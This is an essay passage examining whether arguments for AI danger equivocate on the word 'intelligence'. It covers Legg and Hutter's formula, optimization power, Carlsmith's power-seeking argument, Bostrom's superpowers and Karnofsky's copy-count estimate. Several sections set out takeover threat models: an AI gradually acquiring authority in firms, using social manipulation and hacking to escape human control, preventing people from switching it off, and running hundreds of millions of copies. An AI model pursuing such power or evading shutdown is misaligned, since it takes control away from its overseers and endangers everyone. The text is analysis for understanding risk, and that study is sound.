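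A more basic difficulty is that people can act with the help of an AI only if it helps, and the argument for danger is about an AI that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people would have *other* AI systems to help them. That may well be true, but then human safety depends on how good those systems are and whether they can be trusted, and comparing AI with people who use AI does not establish either.

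Narayanan and Kapoor accept that humans can hardly improve on the machine at chess, but they attribute this to speed. They think that chance limits performance in many other fields, and that trained people have nearly reached that limit. Applying the draughts argument to politics, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. oliviahelens replies that people also seemed stuck at about 40 percent accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins, until the program AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. A long plateau in human performance is therefore weak evidence of a real limit. There could still be one, though, and elections may involve more chance than proteins do. The prediction about persuasion matters more here, because an AI that could talk people into acting against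 their interests would have a way to turn mental ability into power.

They also argue that many of the limits on AI's power are outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the problems this causes have become obvious. An AI that designed a perfect replacement would face the same obstacles as the many people who already have good ideas for improving the system.

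This is a serious objection to the idea that a machine gains power automatically once it is clever enough. It applies less to an AI that doesn't ask permission, since the delays in adopting a new control system wouldn't necessarily slow someone breaking into the old one. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the limits "are (and should be)" external. The words "should be" matter because people have to keep these limits in place, and those who make money by loosening them will try to do so.

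oliviahelens asks how humans developed technology in the first place, if not by intelligence. The question is fair, but it supports a weaker conclusion than she needs. Intelligence could be necessary for inventing things and still not explain why the people of one century have so much more power than those of another, who were born with much the same brains.

### Patel's Stalin

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that he used to define intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. He changed his mind after someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Yet people who imagine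 superintelligence don't picture a more extreme version of Trump.

The alternative is to define intelligence as something like skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes. Under that definition, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height, and notes that physicists do not run the world.

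The conclusion about Stalin is premature because Patel's definition mentions a wide range of domains, and Stalin held power in one position in one country. To apply the definition properly, we would have to ask how he would have done from many starting points without the Red Army, say as a clerk in Lisbon or a castaway with a knife. For the same reason, the army that the indolent prince inherits doesn't count toward his intelligence. Formal versions of the definition, such as the one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, average over many environments in this way.

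Stalin is a harder case than the prince because he did not inherit his position. He was a cobbler's son who outmanoeuvred a party of ambitious revolutionaries, so some of his power must be evidence of skill. It is difficult to say how much. We chose him as an example because he won, just as we chose the general for his four victories, and we cannot rerun history to see how often he would win. Other people with the same gifts may have died in prison or chosen the wrong faction.

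Patel's second point, that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, leaves open how much intelligence matters. One reader asked whether Trump would be more effective with ten more IQ points and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If gaining power depends on charisma, ambition and a willingness to take risks as well as intelligence, the people who gain it won't rank highest in any one of these traits.

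A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that success depends equally on intelligence, charisma, ambition and appetite for risk, and that these traits vary independently and each follow a bell curve. Among a billion people, the person with the highest total will be about six standard deviations above average. (A standard deviation measures spread, and is 15 points on most IQ tests.) Each trait has a correlation of 0.5 with the total, so this person's expected intelligence is about 0.5 × 6 = 3 standard deviations above average, an IQ of 145. That is very high, but more than a million people would have a higher IQ. The most intelligent people would generally not be the most successful, even though intelligence matters as much as any other trait in this model.

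For AI, a lot depends on the assumption that the traits add up. If they do, an AI with enough intelligence could make up for being unremarkable in every other way. If they multiply, no amount of one trait can make up for a complete lack of another. Patel's own account of power is closer to multiplication. He says games like Go and Diplomacy are designed to reward strategic reasoning, whereas real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. An AI that nobody had authorised to do anything would start without that authority or trust.

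An AI that starts with no authority might still acquire it, as the mayor with five election wins did by being good at getting people's trust. Patel allows for this, since he accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. His claim is about the AI that companies are building now. They train it to be very good at valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks these skills are not strongly correlated with power. So the charge of equivocation applies to people who see an AI become brilliant at science and technology and conclude that it is also becoming better at seizing power.

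oliviahelens offers a different reply, that the most powerful humans do max out intelligence in the only way they can: "they hire all the physicists". This helps the argument for danger less than it seems to. It suggests that a powerful group needs intelligence somewhere, but also that the people who supply it tend to end up as employees. Still, oliviahelens adds that computers could do the hiring themselves, employing both people and other AIs.

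### Firms and copies instead of one great mind

Patel thinks that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while national IQ correlates strongly with how well nations do. Patel attributes this to spillover effects, because smarter societies save more and cooperate better. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it acquire an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to beat their rivals through ordinary business competition, and thinks this is a better model than a single AI outwitting the whole world.

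If he is right about nations, then for groups, a large enough advantage in everyday intelligence across a whole workforce would bring a large advantage in getting things done. A familiar weakness in the evidence is that rich countries can also pay for better schools and keep children healthier, so they may score higher on tests because they are rich. But someone who accepts Patel's explanation cannot consistently be relaxed about an economy with millions of AIs as capable as Trevithick.

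The outcome depends on whether AI is more like Trevithick or more like Britain. If it is like Trevithick, others will own what it invents, and the danger would come from whoever owns the firms or from what the firms do to everyone outside them. AI would be like Britain only if it also came to control the wealth and organisations that its work made possible.

Readers of Patel's essay gave reasons to expect the second outcome. One pointed out that a single AI, unlike a human, is already a group, because it can copy itself and share memories between copies. Another reader, on the Effective Altruism Forum, added that human abilities are scattered among different people, so power goes to whoever can direct the others. An AI might combine a physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people, and then run as thousands of cooperating copies.

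Copies of an AI do not automatically cooperate. Two copies that work for rival firms may try to ruin each other, and a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. Agreeing with each other also gives them no authority over people. More importantly, copying reduces the need for authority. Patel says that power comes from getting lots of people to collaborate with you. An AI that can run a warehouse, write its own software and negotiate its own contracts needs fewer people to collaborate, and therefore less of their trust. How many it would still need is an empirical question whose answer will change as robots improve.

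In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl describes corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as forms of superintelligence already around us. Corporations have not taken control of the world from humanity, which is somewhat reassuring. But they are made of people, who can strike, resign, leak documents or refuse an order, and a fully automated firm would have no people to do these things.

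Patel's model removes one version of the danger, or at least makes it much less likely. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes Hanson describing a scenario in which one AI and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find an innovation that lets them improve very quickly. Hanson doubts that this will happen. The newsletter Understanding AI also rejects the idea of a single AI taking over the world, and forecasts a "pluralistic and competitive economy" not too different from the present one.

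Competition among many firms doesn't guarantee that people stay in charge of them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists two ways superhuman AI with bad goals could take control of the future. It could cause rapid destruction through brilliant technology or scheming, or it could gradually accumulate power and resources because these are more available to AI systems than to humans on average. Patel objects mainly to the first scenario, and his automated firms could start the second.

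Suppose a shipping company lets an AI choose its routes, then set its prices, then hire its managers. At each step the owners give the AI authority because it has earned their trust, and because competitors who do the same are taking their customers. The AI gains this authority without having to outwit anyone. After twenty years the owners can still legally dismiss it, but no human in the company knows how to run the business, and most of the firms they could turn to for help are in the same position. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on the AI systems' goals. If those goals are slightly wrong, the owners may notice too late or find it too expensive to act. Better security around one dangerous machine would do little to prevent this, but rules about which decisions a company may hand over might do more.

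## The defence that the technical sense was meant throughout

Patel stopped defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals because that definition seemed to make Stalin the most intelligent person. Many of the people who developed the case that AI is dangerous have kept the definition. They can answer the charge of equivocation by saying that they told readers what they meant by "intelligence", warned them against the everyday sense, and meant the same thing in every premise. On this view, a reader who pictures a chess prodigy has misread the argument and introduced the shift in meaning themselves.

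### From "book smarts" to "superoptimizer"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, complained about this misreading in an early essay. He wrote that people often take "intelligence" to mean book smarts, as in a grandmaster who can't get a date or a professor who couldn't survive outside a university. They then struggle to see why a highly intelligent machine would be dangerous, since they think intelligence is no match for a gun. Yudkowsky answered that guns had to be invented, and that by intelligence he meant whatever enabled humans, and not mice, to invent guns, money and moon rockets.

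In a 2008 post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky reviewed 71 definitions of intelligence that the AI researcher Shane Legg had collected. He dismissed the 18 from dictionaries and the 35 from psychologists as "black boxes containing human parts", and found the ones closest to his own among the 18 from AI researchers. This helps the defence a little, because it suggests that writers on risk took the technical sense from an existing field rather than inventing it to win an argument.

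In *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in the early 2010s, asks readers to think of "efficient cross-domain optimization" whenever he writes the shorter word "intelligence". By this he means skill at achieving many kinds of goals without using a lot of resources. He explains the substitution with the old puzzle about a tree that falls in a forest when nobody is there. Albert says it makes a sound and Barry says it doesn't, but they would agree at once if one of them said "vibrations in the air" and the other "an experience in someone's brain". Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon use the same definition of intelligence in their 2012 chapter, the one whose warning Hanson rewrote with "descendants".

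Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, wrote "machine superoptimizer" where others write "machine superintelligence". They cite research in which ordinary people associate intelligence with being creative, socially competent, careful and not dishonest. Because people like intelligence, they tend to assume that anyone who has more of it also has more of other good qualities. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, for example, suggested that machines may be more moral than we are, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with whatever leads people with higher IQs to commit fewer crimes. A superoptimizer with the goal of making paperclips would be very good at making them in many circumstances, but we would have no reason to expect it to be honest or to decide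 that it had made enough.

The latest version of this defence is in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but all of them turn other kinds of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares call something intelligent if it predicts what will happen and steers events towards some outcome. They don't mind if other people use the word differently, but ask readers of the book not to think of "artificial book smarts".

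These writers stated which meaning of "intelligence" they intended. Their claim of danger is not true by definition, because their definition leaves open whether anyone will build such a machine. But by Stoneham's standard, speakers who intend one meaning throughout also need reasons for each premise under that meaning. Whether these writers have such reasons depends on exactly what the definition requires, and the best way to find that out is to examine the mathematical versions.

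### Legg and Hutter's formula

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from simple games. In one, someone tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps both. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one, which wins half the time, while zero and two each win a quarter of the time. With biased coins another guess may be better, and an intelligent player will notice this and switch.

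The player is an *agent*, the coin-tossing is its *environment*, and the money is its *reward*. Legg and Hutter think that seemingly any problem can take this form. To give the agent a different goal, we change what earns the reward, much as a trainer does with a dog. An agent's intelligence is then its expected reward in every possible environment, added up so that simple environments count for more:

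Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action it might take next, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent might receive next, given the same history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
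- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for all the environments in E, and Υ(π) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of each environment, and it halves with every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the expected answer to what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers and then gives 58, but nobody would call 58 the intelligent answer. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well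 in simple environments, so it scores higher under this weighting for using Occam's razor.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores 1/32, or about 0.03. A generalist that earns 0.5 in each of the two simpler environments and 0.1 in the third scores 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.003, or about 0.19. The generalist is about six times as intelligent by this measure, although the specialist does far better in the most complex environment. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter say that the chess computer Deep Blue would have a very low score. A crude program that kept a table of which actions had earned reward would score higher.

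Since the formula uses *expected* reward, it ignores luck. Legg and Hutter imagine someone who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds any intelligent player will keep saying yes, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

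### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky's own measure starts from a single result. *Measuring Optimization Power*, another of his posts from 2008, asks how improbable it is that an outcome at least this good, by the agent's own ranking, would have come about without anyone trying. Suppose the mayor's town could have built any of 1,024 tram networks, all equally likely if nobody had pushed for one of them. The mayor ranks four of these, including the one the town actually built, at least as high as that one. Chance alone would have done this well 4 times in 1,024, or once in 256. The optimization power is the number of times we must double 1 to get 256:

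log<sub>2</sub>(1,024 / 4) = log<sub>2</sub> 256 = 8 bits

Each further bit halves the size of the target. If only two networks had been that good, the result would count as 9 bits, and the mayor's single favourite would count as 10. A result anywhere in the better half of the list counts as 1 bit, because a random choice would do that well half the time. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the improbabilities are often enormous. For example, randomly shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

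The count is 8 bits however the mayor got the network built, so a king who owned the town and ordered it built would score the same. One reader objected that nothing in the post distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with bits of optimization in any one domain, and that he would address the question the next day. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he did so by dividing optimization power by the resources needed, or by the earlier optimization that had gone into making the agent.

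### The gift of ten billion dollars

Muehlhauser uses an example to explain why optimization power should be divided by the resources used. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he would be much better able to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but he doubts that anyone would say his intelligence had gone up. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) makes the point with two agents who are equally good at getting what they want, where the one that needs far fewer resources seems more intelligent. If two mayors each achieve 8 bits of optimization, one with two million dollars and the other with eight million, the first gets 4 bits per million dollars and the second gets 1.

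We should divide optimization power only by the resources the task required. Suppose Gates's gift takes Muehlhauser from 8 bits to 20. If we divided by everything he owned, the gift would sharply lower his measured intelligence. Even if we count only the required resources, the ratio is hard to interpret because bits don't grow in proportion to dollars. To gain a ninth bit, the mayor might need one more phone call or another billion dollars.

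Legg and Hutter reject the division by resources and call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not think it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

They may not need the division, because their formula already leaves money out. The post *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* objects that, under their verbal definition, a gift of a billion dollars would make someone more intelligent. A reader replied that the mathematics avoids this problem. The formula treats a bank balance as part of the environment. An agent carries only its way of choosing actions from one environment to the next, and most environments contain no banks. The post's author asked whether charisma and physical strength were also part of the environment. The reader answered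 that an algorithm can't be physically strong, but that it might have social skills or be quick to learn them. The formula therefore counts at least some of a politician's charm as intelligence, but it doesn't count the politician's control of an army.

This works well for software and less well for people, whose strength, charm and reasoning all belong to one body. Muehlhauser and Helm object that the formula treats the agent as separate from the world, whereas a real machine is part of the world and uses physical resources to compute. The formula ignores the agent's need for electricity as well as its bank balance, so an AI whose owners can cut off its electricity is in a weaker position than its score suggests.

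Dividing optimization power by resources creates another difficulty for the argument about danger. An AI that needed a dozen power stations to outmanoeuvre humanity might be less efficient than a human strategist, but humanity would still have lost. An extremely efficient AI with almost no resources might lose. The conclusion depends on total optimization power, including whatever the agent gets from money, computers and staff. A defender who defines intelligence as efficiency must therefore add the premise that AI would have, or could get, enough resources for its efficiency to give it control. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

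### Baselines, weights and goals

Optimization power measured in bits depends on a baseline, which is the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing. Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, discussed the example of getting a taco. This counts as 1 bit if half of the people who wander around Berkeley at lunchtime end up with a taco anyway, but 10 bits in a desert where the chance is 1 in 1,024. One reader argued that choosing the baseline is the entire problem, because specifying what is likely by default is nearly the same as specifying what is hard to achieve, which is what we wanted to measure.

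The comparison with gorillas has the same problem, because the definition of optimization power doesn't specify which baseline to use. Clearing a forest is a huge achievement compared with what a few people could do with their bare hands, but routine compared with what a company could do with chainsaws. Humans get credit for everything their ancestors invented under the first baseline, and very little credit under the second.

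Legg and Hutter don't need a baseline, but they need weights for the environments. These weights depend on program length, which varies with the programming language, so they depend on the choice of a *reference machine*, the computer that would run the programs. If another reference machine could describe the environment where the specialist does best in 1 bit but needed 6 and 7 bits for the other two, the specialist would score 0.5 and the generalist about 0.06, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

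Even if the machine is agreed on, it is debatable whether simple environments should count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's attempt to relate intelligence to decision-making in a wide range of environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Giving simple environments more weight is a problem for the argument about danger because a world with parliaments, police forces and several billion people presumably takes a very long program to describe, and so would contribute almost nothing to an agent's score. An AI could outscore every human by doing better in millions of simple worlds and still do worse than us in this one.

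MIRI suggests choosing weights that match our concerns. We care more about whether an AI can do science than about whether it can paint abstract art, and more about what it could do in our solar system than inside a black hole. This is sensible, but the score can be used to assess danger only after someone has decided which abilities are relevant to danger, and critics and defenders may disagree about that.

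The agent's goals also cause problems for the measure. Someone who only wants to watch television at home, and does so every evening, might score very highly, because few of the possible evenings would suit them as well. An observer can also invent a goal to fit any result. If 30 coin tosses produce a jumbled sequence of heads and tails, the observer can suppose that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, which would give the mind 30 bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky's answer is to treat complicated goals as improbable, use some of the evidence to infer what the agent wants and how capable it is, and check whether this predicts what happens next. If it predicts no better than a description without goals, we have no reason to believe the agent has that goal.

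The definition is still meaningful despite these difficulties. Physicists reasoned usefully about heat long before they could define it exactly, and MIRI points out that engineers made progress on self-driving cars without settling whether a car that follows a buried cable counts as one. But the difficulties limit what a defender can claim to have measured. Complexity in Legg and Hutter's sense cannot be computed exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, warn that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward. Yudkowsky concedes in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that nobody can measure optimization power on a real-world problem, so the claim that AI will have more of it than humans is a judgement rather than a measurement.

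### What now counts as evidence

The technical definition removes the ambiguity, but anyone who keeps to it can no longer cite chess victories, examination results or IQ scores as direct support for the premise about AI. Several defenders agree that such tests are poor measures of what they mean by intelligence.

Yudkowsky considers measuring intelligence by skill at chess and rejects the idea. Outside the game, taking the opponent's queen off the board or shooting the opponent is creative rather than illegal, and he wants a definition that gives credit for such shortcuts. Legg and Hutter make a similar objection to IQ tests, since a computer could combine special-purpose programs for completing number sequences and verbal analogies and might get a respectable score while being next to useless at anything else. Muehlhauser, writing soon after the computer Watson beat the champions of the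 quiz show *Jeopardy!*, remarked that it would be helpless if someone dropped it in a lake or expected it to find its own electricity.

Someone who uses these points against a sceptic who associates intelligence with book smarts cannot consistently cite Go and new proofs as direct confirmation of the premise about AI. Those achievements could confirm the premise only indirectly, with the help of the bridging premise, which the definition seemed to make unnecessary.

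Legg and Hutter also say that they don't know how high a person would score on their measure. Much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and in unfamiliar, complex environments people might not do much better than some learning algorithms. This is awkward for the human-dominance argument. If we take the formula literally, a machine might already be more intelligent than we are without threatening anyone, or humans might owe their position to being good at a narrow range of environments that includes the Earth.

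A defender can answer that the formula is only a first attempt and that only the verbal definition matters. Muehlhauser and Helm, for example, accept the idea of achieving goals in a wide variety of environments but consider Legg's mathematics a preliminary step, partly because it covers only agents that seek rewards and not agents with goals about the state of the world. This is reasonable, but then the formula's precision does not support the premises, and we again have to judge by examples who is good at achieving goals.

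The wording of the classic arguments also makes it harder to believe that everyone meant the technical sense all along. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) opens with a 1965 passage in which the statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement by machines. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is the everyday sense of intelligence or very close to it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is likewise about cognitive performance. Both definitions describe thinking, so an argument that starts from either still needs the bridging premise.

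Yudkowsky treats the gains from putting mental work into better minds as an open question, rather than relying on Good's wording to settle it, and lays out a range of answers. At one extreme is an "intelligence fizzle", in which the returns on extra thinking shrink so fast that a million John von Neumanns would accomplish only a little more than one. At the other, an AI improves itself until it can work out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular machines. This second story gives specific steps by which the AI gets from thinking to acting. Readers can doubt each step, but the story doesn't depend on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence".

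### Measuring prediction and steering apart from victory

In the technical sense, the premise about animals explains little if human dominance is our only evidence that humans are better than gorillas at achieving their goals.

Defenders can answer that intelligence can be measured without looking at who won, because Yudkowsky and Soares divide it into prediction and steering, and prediction can be scored on its own. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the sky is blue. If her score were the probability she gave to whatever turned out to be true, she would do best to exaggerate. Claiming 100 percent would score 0.8 on average, while honestly saying 80 percent would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Using the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive. Honesty then has the highest expected score, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong scores minus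 infinity, the logarithm of zero.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the logarithmic scoring rule to other rules that reward honesty because it gives the same total whether we ask about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or one after the other. The score doesn't depend on what the forecaster wants, how rich she is or whether she commands an army, so a prisoner could score higher than the governor of the prison.

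Steering is harder to score because it has what Yudkowsky and Soares call a free parameter, the destination. Whether a pineapple pizza is a success depends on whether the person eating it likes pineapple. Generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled, and a driving instructor can teach people to drive without asking where they will want to go. Once we know the destination, we can judge the steering. The chess program Stockfish's destination is checkmate, and it gets there more reliably than any person.

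We could set humans, apes and machines the same tasks, such as reaching food behind a barrier or predicting where a hidden object will turn up, and compare them without any contest over land. The explanation of human dominance would then have content, because it could be wrong. If gorillas predicted and steered as well as people in these tests, we would have to attribute our dominance to something else, such as our hands or our numbers.

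Such tests are hard to make fair in practice. Legg and Hutter point out that we can't tell an animal what its goal is. We have to guide it with rewards, and if it fails, we may not know whether it couldn't solve the problem or never understood it. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by their other senses, so a test that relied on sight could underrate them. The choice of goals also matters. Legg and Hutter observe that if we judged intelligence by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

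Skill at prediction would not be enough to explain control. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the stock market predicts short-term share prices, across a huge range of companies, far better than any individual, yet nobody worries that it will use this knowledge against us, because it has no goal. But they argue that prediction and steering are hard to separate in a mind that is very good at either. Predicting the physical world well takes planning, because a scientist has to design experiments, notice halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets, and get them.

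This is one of the better reasons for treating scientific success as evidence of steering, but it has limits. An AI's success in steering a research project past technical obstacles is only weak evidence that it could steer past people who have noticed what it is doing and want to stop it, because magnets, unlike people, don't try to stop it. Stockfish funnels every game towards checkmate "short of turning Stockfish off", as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, but it can steer only within the game, so it can't prevent a human opponent from switching it off.

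The defender can define intelligence so that it includes the ability to deal with the switch. The premise about AI then needs evidence from tests in which people resist and the machine has more than one way to respond. Researchers can run small versions of these tests, with simulated companies or with volunteers who try to keep a system from reaching its target. The tests would measure steering separately from who rules the world, as the defence requires. But someone would still have to argue that a machine that beats a dozen volunteers in a laboratory could also beat governments.

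## The defence that restates the argument through particular abilities

Other defenders stop relying on the word "intelligence". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a study written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) uses the word only as a label for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He explains in a footnote that he doesn't mean optimization power or the achievement of objectives, and invites readers who dislike the word to use the list instead.

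He therefore uses "intelligence" in something close to the everyday sense, and an argument based on it would need a bridging premise. He instead bases his argument on three conditions that make an AI system worth worrying about.

### Carlsmith's conditions and steps

- *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when someone does them very well. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
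- *Agentic planning.* The system makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, and carries them out.
- *Strategic awareness.* Its model of the world is good enough to show what it would gain from power over people. It could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

AlphaGo plans, but it models only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not an agentic planner in this sense unless it chooses the words to further its own objectives.

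Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that meets all three conditions may seek power even if nobody gave it that aim. Carlsmith builds on this in a six-step argument that ends in catastrophe by 2070. He estimates the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that meet all three conditions | 65% |
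| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

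The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Someone who thinks it is already possible to build such systems could replace the first figure with 100 percent, raising the product to about 8 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, so the table is more useful for finding where two people disagree than as a forecast.

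The argument links cleverness to the ability to get things done through its definition of advanced capability, which selects tasks by whether they bring power, rather than through any row of the table. This is legitimate, since someone still has to show that AI can do these tasks. But "significant power" is much less than control of the world. The argument needs its fifth step to get from one to the other, and Carlsmith thought that step was more likely to fail than to happen. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, would not by itself mean that humanity had lost control of its future.

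Carlsmith also explains how an AI might begin to gain influence without escaping confinement. Suppose scientists engineered chimpanzees much cleverer than people, kept them in a laboratory, and rewarded them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines and planning election campaigns. In a pandemic, it would be hard to refuse their help. A candidate who went without their advice would lose to one who took it. The chimpanzees would gain influence in the same way as the shipping company's AI, and some might eventually find that they could get more food by taking over.

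### Bostrom's superpowers and Benthall's tasks

Carlsmith's tasks overlap with Bostrom's six superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter that introduces them, gives the use of each one to an AI that wants to take control:

- *Intelligence amplification*, to improve itself
- *Strategizing*, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- *Social manipulation*, to win support and escape human control
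- *Hacking*, to steal money, computers and infrastructure
- *Technology research*, to create weapons and surveillance
- *Economic productivity*, to earn money to pay for the rest

Fodor doubted that an AI would get all six abilities just by being good at planning. If we list the abilities separately, we no longer have to assume that they share a source. An AI also may not need all six at the start, since one that was very good at AI research might be able to give itself the social skills it lacked.

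However, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. Two rivals therefore can't both have the same superpower, and an AI can lose one without getting any worse. A program that could break into every bank today might fail once the banks used equally good programs to find the security holes first. The definition also makes part of the argument circular, because an AI that is better at overcoming opposition than the rest of the world is at opposing it will win more or less by definition. To find out whether an AI has this superpower, we would need narrower evidence, such as how often it gets past a security team that is looking for it.

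Benthall (2015), a critic of Bostrom, proposes this kind of narrowing in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. Benthall objects that discussions of AI risk use "intelligence" vaguely, and recommends assessing the specific tasks that help with almost any goal. For each task, we can ask how hard it is for an AI to keep improving at it. Bostrom calls this difficulty *recalcitrance*. In his model, intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the recalcitrance. If the AI supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. But improvements may get harder to find. If effort is 2*I* and recalcitrance is *I*, then d*I*/d*t* = 2*I*/*I* = 2, and intelligence grows at a constant rate.

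Benthall tries out the method on prediction, which is part of both hacking and manipulation. He models a predictor that uses Bayes' theorem:

P(*H* | *D*) = P(*D* | *H*) P(*H*) / P(*D*)

P(*H*) is how probable the predictor thought a hypothesis was before seeing the data *D*, and P(*H* | *D*) is how probable it should think the hypothesis is afterwards. P(*D* | *H*) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(*D*) is the probability of the data overall. The predictor can improve in four ways:

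- It can calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start with better values of P(*H*), but only by luck, because anything it learns from evidence belongs to the updating.
- It can get better data, which has no fixed limit but requires dealing with the outside world.

Benthall concludes that an AI could not set off an intelligence explosion just by rewriting itself, and that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who can store and use data.

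Benthall's conclusion is too strong, because the limits show that some kinds of improvement must stop somewhere, but not that they stop near human level. An AI that can earn money or break into computers could also get more hardware and data. Still, Benthall's method has turned a dispute about whether intelligence can explode into one about how quickly an AI could acquire chips and run experiments, which is easier to investigate. Carlsmith's argument could hold even if Benthall were right, because it doesn't assume an intelligence explosion.

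### Three hundred million copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues without relying on the word "intelligence" or assuming that AI has a superior mind. He assumes an AI that is roughly as capable as a human and can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He argues that such AIs could still defeat humanity because there might be so many of them.

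Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Suppose that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computation that went into training would then be enough to run one copy for

10<sup>30</sup> / 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 317 million years.

That is the same as running about 300 million copies for a year each. They would outnumber the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one and amount to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

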